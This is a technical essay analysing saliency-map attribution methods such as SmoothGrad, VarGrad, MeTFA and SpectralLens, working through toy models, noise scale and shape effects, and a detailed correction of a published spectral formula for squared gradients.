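| Summary | Product at the origin, each feature | ReLU unit at 0.1 | Two-sine model, feature 1 | Two-sine model, feature 2 |
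|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 1.27 |
| Mean square | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 2.00 |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.0008 | 1.93 |

Hooker and colleagues found that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared gave similar maps, and that both did far better than SmoothGrad on their pixel-removal benchmark. They attribute the similarity to the mean gradient being much smaller than the mean squared gradient for many images. Strictly, the comparison should use the square of the mean gradient, as in the identity, because a gradient and a squared gradient have different units. When mᵢ² is much smaller than qᵢ, the two methods give nearly the same value, as they do for the fast feature of the two-sine model. For the slow feature, they differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

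Absolute values also prevent cancellation, and they keep the units of a slope. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with absolute values and note that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed model, because the mean of an absolute value differs from the absolute value of the mean. That inequality rules out f_σ, but some other function might still have the right gradient. Because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, ∂a₁/∂x2 must equal ∂a₂/∂x1 if (a₁, a₂) is the gradient of a smooth function. For the product, a₁ = E|x2 + ε₂| and a₂ = E|x1 + ε₁|, so ∂a₁/∂x2 = 2Φ(x2/σ) − 1 and ∂a₂/∂x1 = 2Φ(x1/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. These derivatives differ whenever x1 and x2 differ, so no function has this gradient.

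Models that are sums of functions of single features, like the two-sine model, are exceptions. For them, the absolute version is the gradient of a smoothed model, but the model being smoothed is a version of f in which every falling stretch rises instead. The ReLU unit has no falling stretch, so its mean and mean absolute value are equal.

Reporting m and a together is useful because they show how much the positive and negative slopes each contribute to the mean. The positive slopes add (m + a)/2, and the negative slopes subtract (a − m)/2. For the fast feature of the two-sine model, these are 0.77 and 0.50, so the mean is only 0.27 because the two contributions largely cancel.

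### What VarGrad measures

For small noise, a first-order expansion shows what VarGrad computes:

∂ᵢf(x + ε) ≈ ∂ᵢf(x) + Σⱼ εⱼ ∂ⱼ∂ᵢf(x).

The gradient at x is a constant, so it contributes no variance. The noise entries are independent with variance σ², which leaves

vᵢ ≈ σ² Σⱼ (∂ⱼ∂ᵢf(x))².

VarGrad's leading term is thus σ² times the sum of the squared second derivatives that involve feature i, including the mixed ones. For the product, the only nonzero one is 1, so the formula gives the exact variance, σ². The formula does badly on the two-sine model, where the leading term is zero because the second derivatives are zero at the origin. The next term, of order σ⁴, gives the correct 0.0008 for the slow feature but 32 for the fast one, where the true variance is 1.93.

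Seo and colleagues derive the full series and conclude that VarGrad "is independent of the gradient of the score function", and even that its result is unrelated to the saliency map. This is true in the narrow sense that the value of the gradient at x does not enter VarGrad as a separate term. The narrow claim doesn't depend on their smoothness assumptions, because adding a linear function to f shifts the gradient by the same constant at every input and so leaves the variance unchanged.

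VarGrad is still related to the gradient at x, so "unrelated" is too strong. It summarizes gradients at nearby inputs, and the features of f that determine those also determine the gradient at x. For f(x) = eˣ, VarGrad is the squared gradient times a constant that depends only on σ, so either one determines the other. Sarpong and Commey make the opposite mistake by grouping VarGrad with estimators of a smoothed model's gradient. For the product x1x2, VarGrad is (σ², σ²) at every input, while the smoothed model's gradient is (x2, x1).

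VarGrad is hard to interpret as importance because it gives zero for every feature of a linear model, however steep the slope. For f(x1, x2) = 10 x1 + x2² at the origin with σ = 0.2, VarGrad gives (0, 0.16), although the first feature accounts for 99.9 percent of the variance of the output. Sarpong and Commey's other description, that VarGrad highlights features for which the gradient is locally unstable, is better.

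### The variance sandwich

The variance of the output under the noise lies between a quantity computed from SmoothGrad and one computed from SmoothGrad-Squared:

σ² Σᵢ mᵢ² ≤ Var f(x + ε) ≤ σ² Σᵢ qᵢ.

The left-hand inequality is the bound by Zhang and Frank from the previous section. The right-hand one is the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a function can vary by how steep it is on average. One calculation proves both. The Hermite polynomials are polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other under Gaussian noise, so they split f(x + ε) into a constant and uncorrelated pieces of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let Vₖ be the variance of the piece of degree k. Differentiating a Hermite polynomial of degree k gives one of degree k − 1 and multiplies its mean square by k/σ². Therefore

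- σ² Σᵢ mᵢ² = V₁
- Var f(x + ε) = V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + …
- σ² Σᵢ qᵢ = V₁ + 2V₂ + 3V₃ + …

SmoothGrad keeps only the linear piece, while SmoothGrad-Squared includes all the pieces, each weighted by its degree. The numbers for σ = 0.2 are below.

| Model | Lower bound | Variance of the output | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product at the origin | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0032 |
| ReLU unit at 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.028 |
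| Two-sine model at the origin | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.118 |

VarGrad seems more defensible as a way to bound the error of SmoothGrad's linear fit than as a way to rank pixels. By the identity, σ² times VarGrad summed over the features equals 2V₂ + 3V₃ + …, which is at least twice the variance that this fit, the best linear one, leaves unexplained. Half of σ² times the summed VarGrad is therefore an upper limit on the unexplained variance. For the ReLU unit, the limit is 0.0043 and the actual value is 0.0030. For the two-sine model, they are 0.039 and 0.017.

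The upper bound requires a function without jumps. For the step function, SmoothGrad-Squared is zero, just like the mean gradient, but the variance of the output at x = 0.1 with σ = 0.2 is 0.21. Decision trees are also piecewise constant, so averaging squared gradients works no better for them than averaging gradients.

### Shares of the output's variance

In the similar problem of global sensitivity analysis, engineers measure how much each uncertain input to a numerical model contributes to the uncertainty of the output. The standard measure is the Sobol index. When the inputs are independent, the variance of the output splits into parts due to single inputs and parts due to combinations. The first-order Sobol index of an input is the share of the variance due to that input alone, and the total Sobol index adds the shares of every combination that includes it, as *Global sensitivity analysis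 using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (2021) sets out. For the product at the origin, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 100 percent, since all the variance comes from the combination of the two inputs. In the two-sine model, none of the variance comes from combinations, so each input's first-order and total indices are equal.

The same field also uses derivative-based global sensitivity measures, the mean squared derivatives of the output over the distribution of the inputs. SmoothGrad-Squared is this measure for a Gaussian around x. (The "global" in the name refers to distributions that cover the whole plausible range of the inputs, which a narrow Gaussian around one image does not.) Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended earlier results for uniform and normal inputs to a much wider class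 of distributions. In the Gaussian case, the bound is

total Sobol index of feature i ≤ σ² qᵢ / Var f(x + ε).

It follows from the Hermite pieces by counting the degree in feature i alone.

An upper bound on variance can rank features differently from the variance itself, as it does for the two-sine model at σ = 0.2. The slow feature accounts for 66 percent of the variance and the fast one for 34 percent, but SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 0.96 and 2.00. A sine wave of height h and frequency k, averaged over many cycles, has a variance of h²/2 and a mean squared slope of k²h²/2. The fast wave is steep but changes the output little, and squaring its slope turns its frequency of 10 into a factor of 100. The resulting upper bounds on the shares are 66 percent for the slow feature, which is nearly exact, and 137 percent for the fast one, which is uninformative because no share can exceed 100 percent.

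These measures are therefore used mainly for screening. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) describes a way to find unessential inputs with little computation, by computing the bound for each input and discarding those whose bound is small. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) notes that the bounds can be too large to be useful and that some heavy-tailed distributions satisfy no ordinary Poincaré inequality. *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (2026) extends the approach to independent groups of inputs, allowing dependence within each group, which would suit image patches better than single pixels.

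A dark pixel in a SmoothGrad-Squared map can therefore be strong evidence that the pixel is unimportant, because if σ²qᵢ is a tiny fraction of the output's variance, the pixel cannot matter much under that noise. A bright pixel can be weak evidence of importance, since a large σ²qᵢ is compatible with either a large or a small share of the variance. Measuring the shares themselves requires estimating Sobol indices, which takes many more evaluations of the model. *Look at the Variance!* (2021) builds black-box explanations on Sobol-based sensitivity analysis.

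### Signs and medians

The sign probability, P(Aᵢ > 0), keeps the direction of an effect, which squares and absolute values discard, but not its size. In the two-sine model it is practically 1 for the slow feature and 0.59 for the fast one, so the fast feature's attribution is negative in 41 percent of the noisy copies, although its mean is 0.27. For the product the sign probability is 0.5 because positive and negative slopes cancel, whereas it would be 0 if the slopes were always zero.

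*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) builds a significance test on counts of this kind to avoid the mean's sensitivity to extreme values. If nine copies give a pixel the score 0.1 and one gives it 5, the mean is 0.59 and the median is 0.1. The method, called the Median Test for Feature Attribution (MeTFA), explains N noisy copies with scores between 0 and 1 and counts how many of a pixel's scores reach a threshold h. (With signed gradients and h = 0, the proportion would estimate the sign probability.) If the median were exactly h, each score would reach h with probability one half, so the count would follow the distribution of heads in N coin tosses. With 10 copies, the probability that 9 or more scores reach h would then be about 0.011, so a pixel with 9 such scores is significantly important at the 5 percent level. The probability for 8 or more is 0.055, so a pixel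 with 8 is left undecided. The test assumes only that the distribution of scores is continuous, which Gan and colleagues ensure by adding a tiny amount of noise to the scores. The 5 percent error rate applies to each pixel separately, so a map with 50,000 pixels can contain many false positives unless the user corrects for the number of tests.

MeTFA also produces a smoothed map. It sorts the scores of each pixel, finds a confidence interval for the median, and averages only the scores inside it. (By the published formula, 10 copies leave the second to eighth smallest scores, so it drops one low score and two high ones.)

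Gan and colleagues tested stability on 100 ImageNet photographs by adding noise to each one and measuring the standard deviation of the pixel scores. With a ResNet-50, Gaussian noise and 50 copies, MeTFA reduced the standard deviation for gradient maps to 26 percent of its original value. That was 90 percent of SmoothGrad's standard deviation with the same copies, which suggests that the ordinary mean would have reduced it to about 29 percent of the original. Nearly all of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining 50 maps rather than trimming them. Across their comparisons with SmoothGrad on this network, MeTFA's standard deviation was 2 to 11 percent lower.

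The median can also be less stable than the mean. The gradient of the ReLU unit is 1 for more than half of the noisy copies when x is positive, and for fewer than half when x is negative. Its median therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink for every σ, as the plain gradient does, while its mean rises gradually. MeTFA trims the extremes before averaging, which softens the jump when N is small, but Gan and colleagues prove that its smoothed score converges to the median as N grows.

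The results on faithfulness are mixed. Gan and colleagues scored maps on 1,000 images by how much of the prediction the top-ranked pixels could restore, minus how much remained after those pixels were deleted. MeTFA lowered this score from 0.40 to 0.37 for RISE and from 0.47 to 0.43 for ScoreCAM, a method that uses the network's internal activations, but raised it from 0.24 to 0.28 for IGOS, which searches for a mask by optimisation. When they averaged the score over noisy versions of each image, MeTFA scored higher for all three, with 0.85 against 0.38 for RISE. The averaged score naturally favours MeTFA because it rewards agreement with noisy copies, which MeTFA combines. They did not test gradient maps, so the experiment does not show whether a median gradient is more faithful than a mean gradient.

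The evidence is better for using the significance maps as a filter. Gan and colleagues studied a network that segments street scenes, looking for regions outside an object that influenced its segmentation. MeTFA removed 98 percent of the highlighted surroundings for trees and 92 percent for cars, but kept 40 percent for riders, whose bicycles the network plausibly needs. The remaining regions preserved more than 99 percent of the segmentation score under noise.

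### Attributions that move

Means, squares and medians all treat each pixel separately. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, argue that this is a mistake when noise moves an attribution from place to place. Averaging such maps pixel by pixel blurs them. One cause of this movement is max pooling, a layer that passes on only the largest value in a small window. The gradient flows back only to the location of that value, so it jumps to a neighbour if noise makes the neighbour's value the largest.

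Their data are hourly weather fields over France on a grid of 512 by 640 points, about 2.5 km apart. To explain a network's forecast of rain around Paris, they took its gradient with respect to the west–east wind high in the atmosphere. At noise levels that worsened the forecast by less than 1 percent, the centre of the attribution moved by 10 to 15 km on average, or four to six grid points. When the network forecast five hourly steps, each starting from its previous forecast, the shift reached about 115 km.

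WassersteinGrad replaces the pointwise mean with an average that accounts for how far apart pixels are. It takes the absolute values of each map and scales them to sum to 1. The distance between two maps is then the least effort needed to turn one into the other by moving weight between pixels, where moving a unit of weight takes effort equal to the square of the distance it travels. The explanation is the Wasserstein barycenter, the map with the smallest total distance to all the noisy maps. If one noisy map has all its weight on pixel 2 of a row and another has all of it on pixel 4, the pointwise mean puts half on each, while the barycenter puts everything on pixel 3.

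If a single influential weather feature drifted between the copies, pixel 3 is a sensible summary. If the network instead uses pixel 2 in one copy and pixel 4 in the other, the barycenter highlights a pixel that had no influence in either. It is hard to tell these cases apart without ground truth. Essafouri and colleagues describe the displaced positions as physically incorrect, but each noisy gradient is correct for its own noisy input.

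Essafouri and colleagues compared methods on 100 events of heavy rain, with 20 noisy copies of each. On a pixel-removal measure of faithfulness for the five-hour forecasts, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad 0.757, a difference smaller than the standard errors of about 0.016. The methods differed much more in stability. At one hour, WassersteinGrad's map changed direction under perturbation about 21 times less than SmoothGrad's. WassersteinGrad takes about twice as long to compute and loses the signs, which a variant restores by multiplying the barycenter by the plain gradient. The evaluation covers only one forecasting network, and they acknowledge that independent noise at each grid point is not physically realistic weather.

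### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

Summaries that ignore sign also make a large response ambiguous. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) proposes splitting the response into *evidence*, *contradiction* and *fragility*. The method compares two inputs that differ in one factor, such as the same dog on two backgrounds. It reveals both inputs step by step, starting from a common uninformative image, and records the difference between their scores at each step. The score difference between the complete inputs is the reference. If it exceeds a threshold, earlier differences with the same sign count as evidence and those with the opposite sign as contradiction. If it falls below the threshold, every difference along the way counts as fragility.

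For example, suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the differences at three steps are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5. The mean absolute difference is 0.267, of which 0.233 is evidence and 0.033 is contradiction. A second pair with differences of 0.4, −0.4 and 0 also has a mean absolute difference of 0.267, but all of it is fragility. The three parts always add up to the mean absolute response.

Lei You proves that this is the only split that satisfies three requirements: the parts sum to the total, fragility appears only when the final difference is below the threshold, and sign alone separates evidence from contradiction. These requirements almost state the formula outright, and he states that the theorem does not justify the hard threshold. If the final difference rises from just below 0.05 to just above it, the entire response is reclassified.

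The empirical case is stronger. In 30 image models trained so that a colour's effect persisted, vanished or reversed in a new context, contradiction had a correlation of 0.961 with how often the predicted labels swapped, compared with −0.036 for the total response. In 135 classifiers of forest-cover data, evidence tracked preserved effects only slightly better than the total did (0.864 against 0.804), so the gain there comes mainly from the other two parts.

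Lei You then audited 72 models on ImageNet-9, whose images show the same object on different backgrounds. Among cases with almost equal total response, the largest of the three parts matched the independently measured behaviour 96.4 percent of the time, compared with 35.0 percent for the total. The total had to score close to a one-in-three guess because it was nearly the same in every case. A more telling test changed only how the images were revealed. The total response rose by nearly 80 percent and fragility more than quadrupled, but evidence barely changed. So a good part of the magnitude that a perturbation method reports may come from the path it takes through unnatural inputs, although fragility alone does not show whether the cause is the path or something else, such as an input close to a decision boundary.

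## How the noise scale and shape decide the answer

Most of the examples so far used noise with σ = 0.2. Reducing σ to 0.1 changes the mean gradient of the two-sine model at the origin from (0.98, 0.27) to (1.00, 1.21), so the second feature now ranks first.

Mehrpanah and colleagues try to account for this kind of dependence in their paper on spectral properties, which they presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024 and posted online in August 2025. They use Fourier analysis, which writes a function as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. Frequency still refers to changes in one pixel's value, not to fine or coarse detail across the image, although they find that the two tend to go together in practice.

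### The band that the mean gradient passes

Take a single component of the model, h sin(kx), with height h and frequency k. Its gradient is hk cos(kx), so differentiating multiplies the height by k. Averaging over Gaussian noise then multiplies it by e^(−σ²k²/2). Together, the mean gradient multiplies each component by

k e^(−σ²k²/2).

At σ = 0.2, this gain is 0.98 for a frequency of 1, 3.03 for 5, 1.35 for 10 and only 0.007 for 20. It peaks at k = 1/σ, where its derivative with respect to k, (1 − σ²k²) e^(−σ²k²/2), is zero. In signal-processing terms, the gradient is a high-pass filter and the noise is a low-pass filter, so together they form a band-pass filter. The plain gradient has no upper cut-off. A ripple with height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 barely affects the output but has a slope of up to 10, and Mehrpanah and colleagues give this as one reason plain gradient maps look so grainy.

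In the two-sine model, the fast feature starts with the larger slope and loses it much sooner:

| σ | Centre of the band, 1/σ | Mean gradient, feature 1 | Mean gradient, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 0.1183 | 8.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

The features swap rank where e^(−σ²/2) = 2e^(−50σ²), which gives 49.5σ² = ln 2, or σ ≈ 0.118. If the features were pixels with values from 0 to 1, this σ would fall inside the range of 0.1 to 0.2 that Smilkov and colleagues recommend, so two people could both follow that recommendation and report opposite rankings.

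For any fixed k, the gain falls as σ rises, so adding noise weakens the response to slow features as well as fast ones. The slow feature overtakes the fast one because its response shrinks less.

A feature's attribution can change sign as the noise scale σ changes. The function f(x) = 2 sin(x) − 0.3 sin(10x) has a slope of −1 at the origin, but its mean gradient there is 1.55 at σ = 0.2. At σ ≈ 0.09, the mean is zero, so the feature's attribution is zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues show SmoothGrad maps for a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in which some pixels change sign between noise levels. Each sign is correct for the model smoothed at that noise level, but they caution that a negative gradient does not necessarily mean a negative contribution to the prediction.

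Their analysis treats every pixel separately, which suits the two-sine model because that model is a sum of functions of single features. Most image networks are not. For a component that depends on several pixels at once, h sin(k₁x₁ + … + k_d x_d), the mean gradient for pixel i has the gain

kᵢ e^(−σ²(k₁² + … + k_d²)/2).

The damping now depends on the frequencies of all the pixels together. Suppose a component involves 10,000 pixels, each with a frequency of 0.1. The squares of these frequencies add up to 100, the same as for a single pixel with a frequency of 10, so noise with σ = 0.2 removes 86 percent of each pixel's slope. If the component involved only one of those pixels, the same noise would remove 0.02 percent. A pixel can therefore disappear from the map even though the output changes very slowly with that pixel's value.

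### Noise of other shapes

Nothing so far explains why the noise should be Gaussian. Averaging over any noise that is symmetric about zero multiplies a sine wave of frequency k by E[cos(kε)], which depends on the shape of the noise distribution as well as its width. The table gives the mean gradient of the two-sine model at the origin for four noise shapes, all with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Noise | Factor for frequency k | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
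|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | e^(−σ²k²/2) | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Laplace (sharper peak, heavier tails) | 1/(1 + σ²k²/2) | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Uniform between −a and a, with a = √3σ | sin(ka)/(ka) | 0.98 | −0.18 |
| Either −σ or σ, with equal probability | cos(σk) | 0.98 | −0.83 |

The four noise shapes give similar results for the slow feature because every factor is close to 1 − σ²k²/2 when σk is small. Their results for the fast feature differ even in sign, so a report that gives σ but not the shape is missing important information.

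With uniform noise on [−a, a], the mean gradient is the average slope between x − a and x + a, which is the finite difference (f(x + a) − f(x − a))/(2a). Its gain at frequency k is sin(ka)/a. This keeps oscillating between −1/a and 1/a as k grows, so uniform noise on one feature doesn't produce a band-pass filter.

This limits a theorem by Mehrpanah and colleagues, which states that any perturbation distribution is a low-pass filter. The proof uses the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma, which implies that the factor tends to zero at high frequencies if the distribution has a density. Uniform noise has a density, but its factor shrinks only in proportion to 1/k, and the gradient multiplies it by k, which cancels the decay. The two-point noise in the last row has no density, and its factor keeps returning to 1 at ever higher frequencies.

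*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* compares five noise shapes: Gaussian, uniform and three others that it calls Poisson, hyperbolic and sigmoid. It used small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for two of its four scores and larger pretrained networks on ImageNet for the other two. Under SmoothGrad, the shapes scored very similarly. On localization, which measures how well a map picks out the labelled object, the Poisson kernel scored 0.675 and the other four scored between 0.692 and 0.704, compared with 0.641 for the plain gradient. Under FusionGrad, which also adds noise to the weights, the Poisson kernel differed more, scoring 0.28 on invariance while the other four scored about 0.54.

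One possible reason for the similarity is that a component spread over many pixels responds to the sum k₁ε₁ + … + k_d ε_d. By the central limit theorem, this sum is close to Gaussian whatever the shape of the individual noise terms, provided that they have finite variance and no small group of them dominates. The shape would then matter mainly for components that depend on a few pixels. The Poisson kernel, known in statistics as the Cauchy distribution, would be the exception because it has no finite variance. This explanation fits the scores, but the experiment was not designed to test it.

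### The formula for squared gradients

Mehrpanah and colleagues also give a spectral formula for the mean square (their equation 3). In one dimension it reads

E[f′(x + ε)²] = 4π² ∫ ω² S_f(ω) S_√p(ω) dω.

Here ω is the frequency in cycles per unit, so k = 2πω. S_f is the power spectrum of the model, the squared strength of each frequency in it, and S_√p is the power spectrum of the square root of the noise density p. Under the formula, with Gaussian noise, a component with frequency k contributes in proportion to k² e^(−2σ²k²). This contribution is again largest in a band of intermediate frequencies, so fast components would add almost nothing to SmoothGrad-Squared once σ is large enough.

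The formula is wrong, as a direct calculation for f(x) = sin(kx) shows. The squared gradient is

k² cos²(kx) = (k²/2)(1 + cos(2kx)),

a constant plus a wave of frequency 2k. Averaging over the noise damps the wave and leaves the constant alone:

E[f′(x + ε)²] = (k²/2)(1 + cos(2kx) e^(−2k²σ²)).

As σ grows, this tends to k²/2, not to zero. The high-frequency components stay in the map at every noise level, still weighted by the square of their frequency.

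The error is in one line of the appendix. Mehrpanah and colleagues convolve f′ with √p to get a function g, and they correctly show that the energy of g (the integral of g² over all inputs) equals the right-hand side of the formula. They then equate this energy with the mean of the squared gradient. But g at any point is a weighted sum of nearby slopes, so positive and negative slopes cancel before squaring, while the mean of the squared gradient squares each slope before averaging. That mean equals the energy of the product of f′ and √p. A product becomes a convolution in the frequency domain, so the noise smears the spectrum of f′ instead of damping it.

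Two more checks show that the formula is wrong without using a sine wave, whose infinite energy might seem to explain the failure. First, the right-hand side does not contain x, and shifting a function doesn't change its power spectrum, so if the formula held, SmoothGrad-Squared would give the same map for every image. Let f be a smooth bump near x = 0 that is zero everywhere else. At x = 100 with σ = 0.2, the true mean square is practically zero, but the formula gives the same positive number as it does at the bump. Second, the units don't match, because the left-hand side is a squared slope and the right-hand side is a squared output. Mehrpanah and colleagues note the "counterintuitive result" that a distribution with all its probability on one point gives the same expression wherever that point is. They attribute this to placing the origin at the input, but the power spectrum doesn't depend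 on the origin.

The table compares the exact mean square for the two-sine model with the formula. Mehrpanah and colleagues state the Gaussian version of the formula only up to a constant, so I scaled it to match the exact value at σ = 0.

| σ | Exact, feature 1 | Exact, feature 2 | Formula, feature 1 | Formula, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 3.21 | 1.00 | 2.43 |
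| 0.1 | 0.99 | 2.27 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 0 |

The features never swap rank, because the exact value for feature 2 is always at least 2 and the value for feature 1 is always at most 1. The formula incorrectly predicts a swap at σ ≈ 0.084.

### Which conclusions survive

The band for the mean gradient does not depend on the faulty formula. Neither does the observation that SmoothGrad-Squared maps look different at different noise levels, which Mehrpanah and colleagues show for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. They also define inconsistency as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the map without noise and the maps at other noise levels. On 1,000 images, this measure had no clear relation to the network's uncertainty.

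The changes in those maps, which a frequency band cannot explain, may occur because wider noise reaches parts of the model with different slopes. For the single ReLU unit at x = 0.1, the mean square is the probability that the unit is on, which falls as σ rises. For a sine wave, the mean square moves from the squared slope at x towards the average squared slope of the whole wave. As the noise grows, the map therefore depends less on the particular input.

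The paper's proof of Proposition 1 fails because it relies on the band that the faulty formula gives. The proposition states that SmoothGrad-Squared can give contradictory attributions when σ changes, which Mehrpanah and colleagues call the Rashomon effect. The proposition is still true, and the two-sine model can supply an example. If x₁ stays at 0 and x₂ moves to π/20, the fast wave is at its peak and has no slope. The mean square of its slope under noise is then 2(1 − e^(−200σ²)), which is 0 without noise and close to 2 at σ = 0.2. The value for the slow feature stays near 1, so the two features swap rank at σ ≈ 0.059. The fast feature overtakes the slow one as the noise increases, which is the reverse of the mechanism in the paper.

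For squared gradients, whether more noise shifts attribution toward the faster or the slower feature depends on where the input sits on the wave.

### A best scale, or all scales at once

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two remedies for the user's freedom to pick σ, one of which is a rule for choosing it. They treat their formula as an inner product between the model's power spectrum and the band, and look for the σ that maximizes the cosine similarity between the two. The rule requires the model's spectrum to stay the same as σ changes and the similarity to have a single peak. In practice, they sum the entries of the SmoothGrad-Squared map, multiply the sum by σ^(5/2), and take the σ with the largest product. They do this for a whole dataset, one image or a single pixel.

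The true mean square of a sine wave levels off at k²/2 as σ increases, so the product grows without limit and the rule gives the largest σ the user allows. The same happens for the two-sine model. If the formula were correct, the rule would give σ ≈ 0.79/k for a single-frequency model, which is a sensible match between the noise and the wave.

For real networks, the product has a peak. Mehrpanah and colleagues find one in the average over 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and for one of the images they show, the peak is at σ = 0.5 on their scale. Beyond such a peak, the summed squared gradients must be falling faster than σ^(−5/2), so the rule finds the noise level at which the network's gradients start to shrink quickly. That might be a reasonable place to stop adding noise, but the match between spectra does not justify it, so the choice needs a separate argument.

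The other remedy, SpectralLens, avoids choosing a single noise scale by averaging SmoothGrad-Squared over many, with σ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For the two-sine model at the origin, it gives (0.80, 2.13). Mehrpanah and colleagues call the distribution of σ an "explanation prior" and choose a uniform one for simplicity.

SpectralLens is SmoothGrad-Squared with a different perturbation distribution. Drawing σ at random and then drawing Gaussian noise of that width samples from a mixture of Gaussians, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a single Gaussian. The user still has to choose the prior over σ, and that choice affects the ranking. With x₂ = π/20, SpectralLens gives (0.80, 1.87) if σ runs from 0 to 1, but (1.00, 0.29) if it runs from 0 to 0.05. Users who adopt the same prior will get consistent results, as they would if they all used the same fixed σ.

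ArgLens is a map that shows, for each pixel, the σ at which its SmoothGrad-Squared value is highest. Mehrpanah and colleagues read a low σ as a sign that the pixel acts through high frequencies and is sensitive to noise. In their examples, an animal's nose or eye has a lower frequency than the rest of its head, and they suggest that those parts are more stable for the network.

The two-sine model gives little support for this reading. At the origin, both features' mean squares are highest without noise, so ArgLens is 0 for both, even though their frequencies are 1 and 10. At x₂ = π/20, the fast feature's mean square keeps rising with σ, so its ArgLens value jumps to the top of the range while its frequency is still 10. The map depends on whether the input sits on a steep or a flat part of the wave. The faulty formula, as printed, would make ArgLens zero everywhere, because k² e^(−2σ²k²) falls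 with σ for every k. The exact spectrum of √p has a further factor of σ, omitted under the proportionality sign, which would put the maximum at σ = 1/(2k) in one dimension, but the formula still would not describe the mean square. Mehrpanah and colleagues themselves warn against comparing these frequencies between images.

Their tests of the two remedies gave mixed results. On a vision transformer, the deletion score, for which lower is better, improved from 0.209 with ordinary SmoothGrad-Squared to 0.170 with the chosen scale and 0.149 with SpectralLens. On a ResNet-50, it worsened from 0.157 to 0.187 with the chosen scale and 0.169 with SpectralLens.

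An earlier remedy searches for σ by trial and error. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) introduces "adaptive noising" for SmoothTaylor, a method related to both SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. For each input, the search starts with σ equal to the average absolute value of the input's entries, then tries other values and keeps the one with the best evaluation score. The score can measure either how sensitive the prediction is to the highlighted pixels or how noisy the attribution map looks.

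The paper reports that this search gave the best scores of all its runs and calls the result conclusive, but a search that picks σ by a score will naturally do well on that score. The two scores may also lead to different values of σ for the same image, and the user would again have to choose between maps.

### Samples outside the valid range

Another approach is to work out how much noise pixels can take before their values go out of range. If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, noise with σ = 0.15 would push about 12 percent of them out of range, or roughly 18,000 values in each noisy copy of a 224 by 224 colour image.

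*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* proposes using a confidence level to set σ. The user chooses an interval and a probability, then sets σ so that the noise stays inside the interval with that probability. For SmoothGrad, the paper suggests an interval whose half-width is the dataset's maximum value minus its mean. With a maximum of 1, a mean of 0.5 and a probability of 95 percent, this gives σ = 0.5/1.96 ≈ 0.255.

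That is more noise than Smilkov and colleagues recommend, and only pixels near the middle of the brightness range would reliably stay within it. A pixel with a brightness of 0.1 would be negative in 35 percent of the copies.

*AdaptGrad* (NeurIPS 2025) adapts the sampling to limit such out-of-range values, and reports that this removes almost all the noise in plain gradients. Suppose, for example, that such a limit requires 95 percent of a pixel's noise samples to be smaller in magnitude than its distance to the nearer end of the range. Then σ is 0.051 for a pixel at 0.1 and 0.255 for a mid-grey pixel at 0.5. For the ReLU unit at x = 0.1, the mean gradient becomes 0.975 instead of 0.69. This is much closer to 1, the gradient at every possible input.

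The drawback is that the noise scale, and with it the frequency band, now depends on brightness. In the two-sine model, the mean gradient at the same point of both waves is (0.97, 1.76) when the slow feature has the wide noise and the fast feature has the narrow noise. When the widths are swapped, it is (1.00, 0.08). The ranking would therefore depend on which pixel was darker, even if the model responded to both in the same way as before. A completely black or white pixel would get no noise, so the result for a drawing in pure black and white would be the plain gradient.

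Clipping is a cruder way to keep samples valid. It replaces every negative value with 0 and every value above 1 with 1, which also changes the shape of the noise. A pixel at 0.1 with σ = 0.2 would have an average brightness of 0.14 after clipping, so the noisy copies would no longer centre on the image the user wants to explain.

### How far away the noisy copies are

A noisy copy can look nothing like a photograph even if every pixel stays within range. The length of a noise vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which for d independent entries is very close to σ√d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, and σ = 0.15, the length is about 58. Its standard deviation is only about 0.11, so practically every noisy copy is between 57.7 and 58.7 away from the original. SmoothGrad's average is "local" in the sense that the samples surround the input, but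 almost all the gradients come from a thin shell at that distance.

An image can move a distance of 58 and still look natural. Making every pixel brighter by 0.15 moves it exactly that far, and the result is still a photograph. The noise moves it in a different direction. In a patch of clear sky, neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, but in a noisy copy they typically differ by about 0.2. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that natural images near this one vary along 1,000 independent directions. The part of the noise along those directions has a length of about 4.7, and the part that leads away from natural images has a length of 58.0. So nearly all of the movement is away from natural images, and the samples lie far from them.

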